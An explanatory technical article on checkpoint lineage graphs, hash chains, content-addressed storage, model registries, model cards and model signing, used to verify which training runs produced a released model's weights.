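# Checkpoint lineage graphs and hash chains linking model weights to training runs

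## Checkpoints, training runs and the question a lineage record answers

A checkpoint lineage record is a history of how a trained AI model got its weights. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A lineage record lists each checkpoint, the training run that produced it and the earlier checkpoint it came from. Cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from the data, make later changes to the record detectable.

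Developers use a lineage record for tasks such as recovering from crashes and tracing where a problem began. A regulator or customer may want one to learn what training went into a model. Claims about that training rest mostly on trust and reputation, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

### What a checkpoint holds

In each training step, the program runs a batch of data through the model and computes how changing each weight would affect the error (the gradient). An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. The usual optimizers belong to the Adam family and keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages affect the next update, so a program can't resume training exactly from the weights alone. It also needs the optimizer state, which includes the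 averages, as well as the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

The other data in a training checkpoint takes up more space than the model's weights. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Its 156 files held 13 GB of weights, 82 GB of optimizer state, and about 40 MB of settings, random seeds and other bookkeeping. Most released models include only the weights, which here would be about a seventh of the checkpoint. One exception is OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the optimizer state. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that used this state to resume training from the end of the institute's first stage.

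Large runs save checkpoints often because they fail often. Maurya and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,000 processors for 54 days and had a failure about every 2.8 hours. Even without a hardware fault, the loss (the measure of error) can suddenly jump, and the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), an unusually full account of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a save about every 250 steps. The team clears older checkpoints off its cluster over time and usually keeps a milestone every 5,000 steps. Its model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, took 1.1 million steps of pre-training, which implies about 4,400 saves and 220 milestones. The public release contains 69 checkpoints of this model from all stages of training, so an outsider can inspect fewer than one in sixty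 of the states the developer saved.

The stretch of training between two successive saved checkpoints is a segment.

### From single runs to a lineage graph

A run is one continuous execution of a training program under a stated configuration. Few released models come from a single run. Pre-training comes first and teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues this prediction training on a smaller set of selected data. Supervised fine-tuning follows and trains the model to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimizer makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

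The six checkpoints of OLMo 2's smallest model form the simplest arrangement, a straight line. Pre-training produces the first checkpoint, and each later stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. Those later stages are mid-training, fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and two stages of reinforcement learning.

Other training histories branch and rejoin. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran mid-training for their 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel and merged the results. They then trained several variants from the Olmo 3 base models, one to reason at length, one to answer briefly, and one by reinforcement learning alone. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of its largest model, combined their weights into one model in a few minutes, and fine-tuned the merged model.

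Recording such a history requires a directed graph rather than a list. In a lineage graph, each node is a checkpoint, and each link connects a checkpoint to one the developer made from it and records the operation used. Six kinds of link cover the cases above.

| Link | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Training goes on from a saved state, in the same run or as the next stage | OLMo 2's mid-training, from the end of pre-training |
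| Restart | The developer relaunches an interrupted run from its latest checkpoint or an earlier one | Recovery from hardware faults and loss jumps in *K2-Horizon* |
| Fork | Two or more branches of training start from one checkpoint | The five specialists in *K2-Horizon* |
| Merge | A computation combines the weights of several checkpoints, without training | The two mid-training runs in *Olmo 3* |
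| Re-initialise | Fresh values replace some or all of the weights or optimizer state before training goes on | The largest K2-Horizon model, which kept its weights but lost its optimizer state halfway through pre-training |
| Convert or quantise | A program rewrites the weights in another file format, or rounds them to fewer bits | The 23 quantised builds in *K2-Horizon* |

Even a restart can have more than one parent checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system that saves a model's layers at different times and, after a crash, rebuilds the model from the newest saved copy of each layer. Because those copies can come from different training steps, the original run may never have been in the resulting state.

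A graph of seven nodes can represent a simplified history of the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model. Node A is the random starting weights. Pre-training turns A into B and then B into C, two checkpoints saved late in the run. D is the average of B and C (the K2 Team averaged six checkpoints). Mid-training turns D into E, and supervised fine-tuning turns E into F. Users download G, a quantised copy of F. D is the only node with two parents, and every path back from G ends at A.

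### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a 95 GB checkpoint. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), a US federal standard, specifies SHA-256. NIST, the standards institute that publishes it, calls these hash functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs that produce the same one.

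Changing one bit of a checkpoint will almost certainly change its digest, and the new digest bears no visible relation to the old. Comparing digests therefore shows only whether two checkpoints are identical, not how similar they are. Two checkpoints one training step apart have digests as different as those of two unrelated models. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the digest, though developers can reduce this problem by hashing the arrays of numbers instead of the files.

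A published digest is a commitment, a value that fixes the data without revealing it. When the developer later hands over the checkpoint, anyone can recompute the digest and compare it with the published one. The data stays secret only if it is hard to guess. Nobody can guess billions of weights, but an entry such as "reinforcement learning: none" has few possible values, and an outsider could hash each of them until one matched. The standard remedy is to attach a long random string to the entry before hashing it.

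A commitment's value depends largely on when it is made. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol for checking training that a customer has outsourced to a provider. The provider commits to its saved states before the auditors draw the intervals they will check, so it cannot repair just those intervals. *SciCheck* (2026) works similarly, and takes the random draw from a source that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

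A run with thousands of checkpoints would need thousands of published digests. A Merkle tree replaces them with one. The structure is familiar from the public logs of website certificates that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Take four checkpoints $c_1$ to $c_4$, write $H$ for the hash function, and let $\|$ mean joining two strings end to end. The developer computes:

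- four leaves, $h_1 = H(c_1)$, $h_2 = H(c_2)$, $h_3 = H(c_3)$ and $h_4 = H(c_4)$
- two digests above them, $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$ and $h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4)$
- the root, $R = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$

The developer needs to publish only $R$. To show later that $c_3$ was in the tree, the developer sends the verifier $c_3$ and two digests, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes $c_3$ to get $h_3$, joins it with $h_4$ and hashes again to get $h_{34}$, then joins $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ and hashes once more. If the result equals $R$, $c_3$ was the third checkpoint in the tree. To pass off a different checkpoint, the developer would have to find two inputs with the same digest.

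This inclusion proof took two digests, and each doubling of the tree adds one. A proof for a tree over $n$ checkpoints needs at most $\log_2 n$ digests, rounded up. For 1,000 checkpoints, that is ten digests, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which take up 320 bytes with SHA-256. For the 4,400 saves of the K2 Team's model, it would be thirteen. The proof does not show how $c_3$ was produced. A developer can put an invented checkpoint into a tree as easily as a real one, and can leave a real one out.

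### The audit question

A developer, called the prover in the literature, declares the runs behind a released model, and a verifier wants to know whether the weights came from those runs and no others. Choi and colleagues formalize this question for training data. The prover has trained weights $W^*$ on a dataset $D^*$ but may claim to have used a different dataset $D$. It hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. A valid protocol must accept an honest transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, reject any false transcript that the prover could feasibly compute, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both far below one half.

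Repeating the whole training run would take the verifier as much compute as the original, and hardware noise would still keep the final weights from matching exactly. Checks that use less compute have to sample. Choi and colleagues accept that such a protocol will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points, and they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

This concession matters for reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring the chips used in large training runs, lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the properties a verifier might check. But the K2 Team's search specialist had 40 steps of reinforcement learning after 450,000 steps of pre-training. Its average score on its training tasks rose from 55.4% to 61.8% and was flat after step 20. Each of these steps involves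 about 2,000 attempts at long tasks, so the compute it uses is not comparable to that of a pre-training step. Even so, a verifier checking the share of steps would hardly notice this run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) sets a stricter aim, which is to show that a model had "no undeclared updates".

Suppose a developer publishes the graph from A to G and declares that no run in it used reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, in which a model acts over many turns with tools such as a search engine or a command line. The K2 Team makes a broader declaration, that its 32-billion-parameter model had no reinforcement-learning stage of any kind. It also publishes logs of seven runs for that model. One pre-training run, four mid-training stages and two fine-tuning phases would account for all seven.

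The declaration covers only the model's own training runs. The K2 Team included recorded agent behaviour in the data from mid-training onwards, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a mid-training recipe that also includes a small share of it. To generate tasks and solutions for the fine-tuning data, the K2 Team relied mainly on two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This is distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs without transferring weights. A model can therefore learn the behaviour of an agent trained by reinforcement learning while the declaration remains true.

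### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A lineage record may be used to support three different claims: that a file's bytes are unchanged, that its weights descend from a particular checkpoint, and that the declared runs were all the training. Suppose that, in the example, the developer secretly trained a copy of E by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, obtained an eighth checkpoint H, started the fine-tuning from H instead of E, and left H out of the graph. The file G would still match its published digest, so its bytes would be unchanged, and F would still descend from E, through H. The third claim would be false because the declared runs would not include the reinforcement learning that produced H.

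A verifier who has the right digest can check whether a file's bytes have changed. Showing that one model descends from another requires evidence of how its weights arose, either from repeating part of the training or from comparing the two models' weights. Public records offer little such evidence. *modelDNA* (2026) describes parentage on Hugging Face, which hosts nearly three million model repositories, as "almost entirely on the honor system", and cites a finding that more than 60% of models there document no parent.

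Completeness is harder to establish because it is a claim that no unrecorded training took place. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer can declare that training began at the finished weights, which gives a consistent record that hides the entire history. A verifier can require an approved starting point, but that does not reveal a later run that the developer left out.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's work in the same way: checking that declared uses of computing power were what the developer said, and checking that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Shavit tries to combine the two. Chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would have to account for each hash with a training transcript. The guarantee would cover only the chips that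 the verifier can monitor.

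## Naming stored checkpoints by a hash of their contents

Each node of a lineage graph needs a name that can refer to only one checkpoint. A file name such as "step-50000" doesn't guarantee this, because anyone with write access can put different data under it. A content address is a name that a program computes from the stored bytes, usually by hashing them. Anyone who fetches a checkpoint by its content address can hash the bytes they receive to confirm that it is the right one.

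Storage systems compute these addresses for whole files, chunks of files, or tensors. A tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up a model, such as a weight matrix in one layer.

### Files, chunks and tensors

Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension to the version-control program Git, identifies each file by a hash of its entire contents. When a developer adds a checkpoint file to a repository, Git LFS computes its SHA-256 digest, moves the file to a path built from that digest, and leaves a pointer in its place. The pointer is a short text file containing the digest and the checkpoint's size in bytes. Git's history therefore records which version of the weights belonged to each revision without storing the weights themselves.

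Xet, the storage system behind the Hugging Face model hub, cuts files into chunks using the procedure described in Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm*. A program reads the file one byte at a time and keeps a 64-bit number, $h$. For each byte, it doubles $h$, drops any overflow, and adds a constant that depends on the byte's value. When 16 particular bits of $h$ are all zero, the chunk ends and $h$ returns to zero. That happens by chance about once in $2^{16}$ bytes, so chunks average roughly 64 KiB, with a minimum of 8 KiB and a maximum of 128 KiB.

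The doubling pushes each byte's influence out of $h$ after 64 steps, so the content just before a cut determines where the cut falls. Inserting a few bytes into a file changes only the chunks around the insertion. With cuts at fixed positions, every later chunk would change too, as Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* illustrates. Xet then hashes each chunk and stores identical chunks once. According to Hugging Face, uploads to the hub also need a Git LFS pointer with the SHA-256 digest of the whole file, so hashes identify both the file and its chunks.

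*ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) hashes each tensor separately. It reads the tensor boundaries from the file's header, so it doesn't have to search for places to split the file.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes only the last eight of a model's 80 layers. The file digest changes, and a verifier can't tell from it that most of the model stayed the same. About nine-tenths of the chunks still match, but a chunk digest doesn't show which part of the model the chunk came from. Tensor digests match for the first 72 layers and differ in the last eight, so the verifier can see which layers changed. Matching tensor digests are also good evidence of copying, since two separate runs would not arrive at the same millions of values. Tensors that hold a constant, such as all ones, are an exception.

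Ordinary training updates every layer at once, so none of the three levels helps much. A 64 KiB chunk holds 32,768 16-bit weights and a large tensor can hold tens of millions, and changing any one weight changes the digest of the chunk or tensor that contains it. Successive checkpoints of a pre-training run will therefore share few digests or none.

Wang and colleagues measured how much storage deduplication saves at each level. Their sample was 3,048 models from Hugging Face, totaling 43 TB, and most were fine-tuned versions of a few base models.

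| Unit hashed | Average size | Distinct digests | Storage saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3.8 GB | 12,465 | 3.2% |
| Layer | 433 MB | 96,643 | 5.4% |
| Tensor | 45 MB | 923,384 | 8.3% |
| Chunk | 0.09 MB | 520,551,953 | 14.8% |

Chunks save the most space partly because they can match pieces of a tensor. When a fine-tuner adds words to a model's vocabulary, the tensor that stores the vocabulary gains rows and gets a new digest, but most of its old chunks still match. Chunks need an index of about 32 GB, compared with 56 MB for tensors. Tensor digests are more useful for a lineage record because there are few of them and each identifies a named part of the model.

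*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, addresses tensors with xxHash128, which is very fast but not cryptographic. That is adequate for finding accidental duplicates. A lineage record needs a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, because the developer is the party under examination and might be able to construct two different tensors with the same xxHash128 value.

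### Why equal weights can have different digests

Two files in the same format can hold identical weights but have different digests, for example because their headers differ. In safetensors, a common format for released weights, a file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the header may also contain free-form notes and end in any number of spaces. Adding a note or a space changes the file's digest but not its weights.

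The order of tensors in a checkpoint file can change its hash too. Some programs write tensors in the order the model uses them, and others sort them alphabetically. Wang and colleagues also found many custom naming schemes.

Large models also come in several files, called shards. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* gives a limit of 2 to 5 GB per file, depending on the customer's plan, so 140 GB of weights would need at least 28 files there. According to its source code, the conversion library onnx-safetensors adds tensors to a shard in their current order until the next one would push the shard over a size the user chooses. Choosing a different size divides the tensors differently, so every shard's digest may change.

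The bytes also depend on the number format. Most language models use bfloat16 (BF16), which stores each weight in 16 bits. Converting BF16 weights to 32-bit numbers preserves their values exactly, but it doubles the file size and changes every digest.

A canonical form removes these accidental differences by fixing one way to write the weights down before hashing them. No such form is in general use, but a workable one needs only a few rules:

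1. Reassemble any tensor that training split across processors, and give every tensor a name from an agreed list.
2. Write each tensor's values in a fixed byte order, row by row and without gaps, as safetensors already does.
3. Hash each tensor together with its name, number format and shape: $d_i = H(\text{name}_i \,\|\, \text{format}_i \,\|\, \text{shape}_i \,\|\, \text{values}_i)$, with the length of each field in front of it so that two fields can't run together.
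4. Sort the tensor digests by name and hash the list, or build a Merkle tree over it, to get one digest for all the weights.

The resulting hash doesn't depend on sharding, header notes, padding or the order in which a program saved the tensors. The agreed list of tensor names takes the most work to define. Some programs store a layer's query, key and value matrices as one tensor and others as three, so the rules have to specify which version to hash.

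### Lower precision needs its own link

No canonical form can make a quantised model match its parent, because the weights are no longer equal. Rounding a 32-bit weight to BF16 discards 16 bits, so about 65,000 different 32-bit values round to the same BF16 value. Quantising to 8 or 4 bits discards more. A verifier who holds only the rounded file can't recover the original weights, and so can't compute the parent's digest.

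A lineage graph therefore needs a separate link for each conversion. The link should record the digests of the parent and the result, the conversion program and its version, and every setting, including any sample data that the program used to choose its rounding. A verifier who has the parent can then repeat the conversion and compare digests, provided the program gives the same output each time. Wang and colleagues propose something similar to save space. Many repositories hold several quantised versions of one model, and a hub could store only the base model and the settings, then generate each version on request.

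In the seven-node example, if the developer publishes the quantised copy G but keeps F private, outsiders can't test even this last and simplest link.

### What a digest of the weights leaves out

A digest of the weights doesn't cover the rest of a training checkpoint, so two checkpoints with the same digest can continue differently.

Two checkpoints with identical weights can train differently if their optimizer states differ. Suppose both contain the same weight, the current gradient is 0.1 in each, and the learning rate is $\eta$. Adam moves the weight by $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ and $v$ are its running averages of gradients and squared gradients. In the first checkpoint the optimizer state is fresh, so after Adam's bias correction the new gradient gives $m = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$, and the weight moves by $-\eta$. In the second, recent gradients had the opposite sign and left $m =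 -0.1$ and $v = 0.01$. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, the new $m$ is $0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$, while $v$ stays at 0.01, so the weight moves in the opposite direction, by $+0.8\eta$.

The largest K2-Horizon model lost its optimizer state halfway through pre-training. A hash of the weights alone would be the same just before and just after the loss, so a lineage graph that identifies checkpoints by such hashes would show one node where it should show two.

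A fuller record would give each checkpoint several digests: one for the weights, one for the optimizer state, one for the random-number state and data position, and one for all of them together. Outsiders could hash a released model's weights and compare the result with the weights digest. Anyone who wanted to resume the run, or repeat part of it to check a link, would need all the data these digests cover.

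### The cost of keeping every checkpoint

A digest takes up 32 bytes, so a developer can keep it forever. But a verifier can't rebuild a checkpoint from its digest, so once the developer deletes the checkpoint, nobody can re-test that part of the run.

In a common arrangement for training a 70-billion-weight model with Adam, the program computes with 16-bit weights for speed. Many updates are too small to register at that precision (the next BF16 number after 1 is 1.0078), so the optimizer applies updates to a 32-bit copy called the master weights. Adam also keeps two running averages, or moments, for each weight, using 32 bits for each average.

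| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 140 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 280 GB | 280 TB |
| First Adam moment | 4 | 280 GB | 280 TB |
| Second Adam moment | 4 | 280 GB | 280 TB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 980 TB |

A thousand full checkpoints come to nearly a petabyte. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing 8.5 petabytes less at Amazon's standard prices would save more than $2.2 million a year. At that rate, storing this run's checkpoints would cost about $250,000 a year, which a developer that can afford to train such a model can probably afford. At the same 14 bytes per weight, all of the roughly 4,400 saved checkpoints of the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model would take about 2 petabytes, and the 220 milestones about 99 TB.

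### How far compression helps

Removing exact duplicates saves little space when models differ slightly in every tensor. Delta compression stores one model in full, as the base, and only the differences for the others. *ZipLLM* computes the differences with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. If a BF16 weight moves from 1 to 1.0078, only its last bit changes, and the XOR is fifteen zeros and a one. Fine-tuned models differ from their base mostly in these low-order bits, so the XOR is largely zeros and a general-purpose compressor can shrink it. Together with removing duplicates, this cut the storage needed for the 3,048 models by 54.1% without losing any information.

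*TensorDex* goes further by choosing a base for each tensor instead of each model. Most repositories don't declare a parent, so it computes an 8 KB fingerprint of each tensor, estimates from two fingerprints what fraction of the bits differ, and predicts how well one tensor would compress against the other. Lan and colleagues tested it on 2,890 models. Removing exact duplicates reduced the total from 44.9 TB to 40.1 TB, and delta compression then reduced the remainder by 70.5%, to about 12 TB. *ZipLLM* reduced the same remainder by 53.4%. The version of *TensorDex* that saved 70.5% processes 9.8 GB per second, while a faster version reached 22.9 GB per second and saved 65.1%.

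The best base for compressing a tensor often comes from a model other than the parent. Lan and colleagues found that the best bases for four tensors from one fine-tuned Qwen model were in four different models. The references to bases in such a store are therefore not reliable evidence of lineage. They can also change, because the system picks a new base when someone deletes the old one. The content address stays the same because *TensorDex* computes it from the uncompressed bytes. *TensorDex* also checks each restored tensor against this address.

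Both systems handled published weights, mostly from fine-tuned models. Neither paper reports measurements for successive checkpoints of one run or for optimizer state, and there are reasons to expect smaller savings in both cases. Hugging Face's specification lists checkpoint updates among the small edits that might require uploading "kilobytes instead of gigabytes", but an upload can be that small only when training leaves most of the file unchanged.

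Optimizer state is harder to delta-compress. The K2 Team usually saves every 250 steps. With a decay rate of 0.9, only $0.9^{250}$ of the old first moment, or about four parts in a trillion, remains after that interval, so the earlier checkpoint is of little use as a base. With a decay rate of 0.999, 78% of the old second moment remains, but at 0.95, a common choice for language models, almost none does. The 32-bit master weights also have 16 more low-order bits than BF16 weights, and those bits are the most likely to change.

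If the best *TensorDex* rate applied to the 16-bit weights and nothing else shrank, a 980 GB checkpoint would shrink by 99 GB, or 10%. Deleting the 16-bit weights and recomputing them from the master weights when needed would save 140 GB. Weights may well compress better than this late in a run, when a low learning rate keeps successive checkpoints close together, but confirming that would require measurements on a real run.

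### Hashing at the speed of training

Hashing can also take time. SHA-256 normally processes its input one block at a time, feeding each result into the next step. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 GB in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that rate, a 980 GB checkpoint would take about 49 minutes.

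*Sentry* hashes the weights on the GPU, where they already are during training. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to a separate thread, and combines the results in a Merkle tree. For GPT2-XL, this was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU when both used SHA-3, another standard hash function. The gain with SHA-256 was smaller, at most 52 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The most efficient version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory. *Sentry* can also produce a digest for each layer, and it can hash a checkpoint before the program writes it to disk, which leaves less opportunity to swap the data before it is hashed.

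The largest model in these tests was GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards. Hashing should still scale, because a large run spreads its checkpoint over many GPUs and each can hash its own part. CPUs can also split the work. *ZipLLM* hashed tensors in parallel at 39.7 GB per second on one 96-core server. At that rate, hashing 980 GB would take about 25 seconds, though the rate depends on the hash function.

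Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of GPU. A digest from their tree differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same bytes, such as the one in a Git LFS pointer. A lineage record therefore has to state the block size and tree layout as well as the hash function. Otherwise, a verifier with the right checkpoint could compute a different digest and wrongly conclude that someone had altered the checkpoint.

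## What registries, signatures and model cards record about parentage

A digest identifies a checkpoint but doesn't show where it came from. Developers usually keep that information in a model registry, a database of an organization's models and their versions. Public hubs keep some of it on each model's page. In both places, software records some of the information and people enter the rest.

### Registries and experiment trackers

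MLflow is an open-source program for recording training runs and the models they produce. When a developer registers a model, MLflow gives it the next version number under its name and records the registration time. The entry can also contain a run ID, which identifies the run that produced the model, and a source, which is the location of the saved files.

MLflow fills in these fields itself if the training program registers the model during the run. But MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* also documents a command that accepts any run ID and source the caller supplies, and explains how to register a model trained without MLflow. An entry for such a model records when someone added it, but nothing about its training.

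The entries in MLflow's examples have no field for a parent model. To find which checkpoint a fine-tuning run started from, a verifier would have to check the run's settings, or tags and descriptions that people write by hand and can edit at any time. Developers can also permanently delete a version. The gap in the version numbers then suggests that another model existed but doesn't identify it.

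Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial service, builds a lineage graph whose nodes are runs and stored files, which it calls artifacts. An arrow leads from each input artifact to the run that used it, and from the run to each artifact it produced. A user can trace a released model to the run that logged it, then to that run's inputs, and so on back to the raw data. NVIDIA tracks its Nemotron models this way. According to NVIDIA's *Artifact Lineage & W&B Integration*, the pipeline assigns a version to every data transformation and every checkpoint, and links them.

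The arrows depend on the training code, which has to call one function to mark an artifact as an input and another to mark it as an output (W&B, *Explore artifact lineage graphs*). In the earlier example, where a developer secretly trained checkpoint H by reinforcement learning and started the fine-tuning from it, the code could mark E as the input and then load H from disk. W&B would then show F as a child of E. An engineer could also accidentally lose a link by loading a checkpoint from a file path without marking it. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that trackers like W&B typically hold unauthenticated metadata, so a verifier has no proof of who wrote an entry or whether someone changed it later.

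Hugging Face records a model's parentage in its model card, a text file that describes the model. The uploader can name a parent in the `base_model` field, or list several parents for a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the hub then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantised copy or an adapter (a small set of extra weights for use with the parent). The uploader can override this classification.

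The `base_model` field holds a repository name, such as "HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta", not a digest. The repository's owner can replace its files, so even a correct entry doesn't identify a particular checkpoint.

| System | Filled in automatically | Supplied by a person or their code | Where the parent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Version number and times; run ID and source if the run registers its own model | Run ID and source in other cases; tags, aliases and descriptions | No separate field |
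| W&B | Version, creation time and file size | Marks for inputs and outputs; names, types and descriptions | Among the run's inputs, if the code marked it |
| Hugging Face | Type of relationship; some card metadata, if the uploading library adds it | `base_model`; corrections to the type | `base_model`, as a repository name |

### How complete the public record is

Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026. They found usable parent information for 25.8%, or about 710,000. Even among the most downloaded fifth of models, 54.3% lacked this information, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile for downloads.

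Models with no parent to name explain little of the gap, since fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on the hub by 2025, by the same group's count. A more likely reason is that the field is optional. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

Some existing entries are wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit fields in ways that misrepresent the true lineage. Suppose someone quantises F to make G and reuses F's model card. That card names E as the parent, so G appears to be a child of E, and F disappears from G's history. The person who copied the card may not have meant to mislead anyone.

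Other model cards may name the wrong parent. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues write in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that users must take model cards at face value because nothing prevents a publisher from making false claims. The 25.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of repositories that name the right parent. Finding the errors would require comparing the models' weights.

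### How model signing works

A model card doesn't prove who wrote it, and it isn't tied to particular files. Digital signatures can fix both problems. A signer uses a secret private key to sign a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that the data hasn't changed since.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for applying this to models, called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe several ways to supply the keys. The default in the accompanying software is Sigstore, a service built for signing open-source software. Signing with Sigstore takes five steps:

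1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces that the model reads. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The signer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to the public key. An automated training pipeline can use an identity of its own. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, so the signer has no permanent key to protect.
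3. The program signs the whole manifest with the private key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log is a Merkle tree, and it returns an inclusion proof for the new entry.
5. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file, which the developer publishes next to the model.

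To verify a model, a user states which identity should have signed it. The program checks the signature, certificate and inclusion proof, then hashes the downloaded files and checks that they all match the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with a signed copy of an IBM Granite model, which fails verification after its configuration file is deleted, even though the weights are intact. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases.

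Because OMS hashes files, its signatures stop verifying once a model is re-sharded or quantised. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) deals with the case where users run a quantised version of the model the developer signed.

### What a signature shows

A successful check shows that someone in control of the expected identity signed exactly these files, and the log entry shows when. The log also helps expose misuse. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that users can confirm they have the same version as everyone else, not one made specially for them. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. Misuse is a realistic concern because researchers have found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, any of which might let an attacker upload a model in someone else's name.

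A signature does not show how the developer made the files. The developer who hid the reinforcement learning behind H could sign G, and every check would pass.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, distinguishes two claims that a signature can support. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain digest, and a provenance claim states that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. Both end with the words "as attested by identity A".

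OMS signatures currently cover only integrity. The signed statement can hold more, and the software's developers plan to add model-card information to it, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes trusted provenance as "a future step".

Even with a signed list of parents, the verifier would still be relying on the developer's word. CoSAI accepts this and recommends that users first decide whether to trust the signer, then believe what the signer has attested, and reduce their trust if a claim turns out to be false. That works well for claims that people can test, such as a benchmark score. But a secret training run may never be discovered, so the threat of lost trust does less to deter developers from hiding one.

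Signed claims are more useful to an auditor than unsigned ones because a developer who signs a list of training runs can't plausibly deny having made it. If the list is also in a public log, the developer can't quietly replace it with another.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. A developer who signed and logged every checkpoint when it was saved would have dated evidence that each one existed at that time, whereas signing only the released model provides no such evidence about its ancestors.

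### Who signs models

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing as the step just before publication. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under an IBM identity and calls the feature experimental.

Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Uploaders have to do almost nothing, which should help adoption. However, the signature identifies only the uploader, who may not have trained the model.

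On Hugging Face, publishers can sign their uploads with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite findings that fewer than 2% of models there are signed this way. Few developers signed their packages on the main repository for Python software either. Many of those signatures were impossible to verify, and the maintainers removed the feature.

Signatures help only if someone checks them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking them when a server downloads a model is still manual. Signatures can also go missing as models move between organizations. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the GitHub user ralphbean traces a model from its developer through a public hub to a company's internal registry, where the company may keep all, some or none of the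 signed statements that came with it. If the original signature covers the other statements, removing any of them makes that signature useless too.

### Statements that link a model to its inputs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has extended its standard for recording the history of photographs and other media to cover models. The record is a signed manifest, called a Content Credential, that lists the model's ingredients. Each entry can include a location and a digest, which makes it more precise than Hugging Face's `base_model` field.

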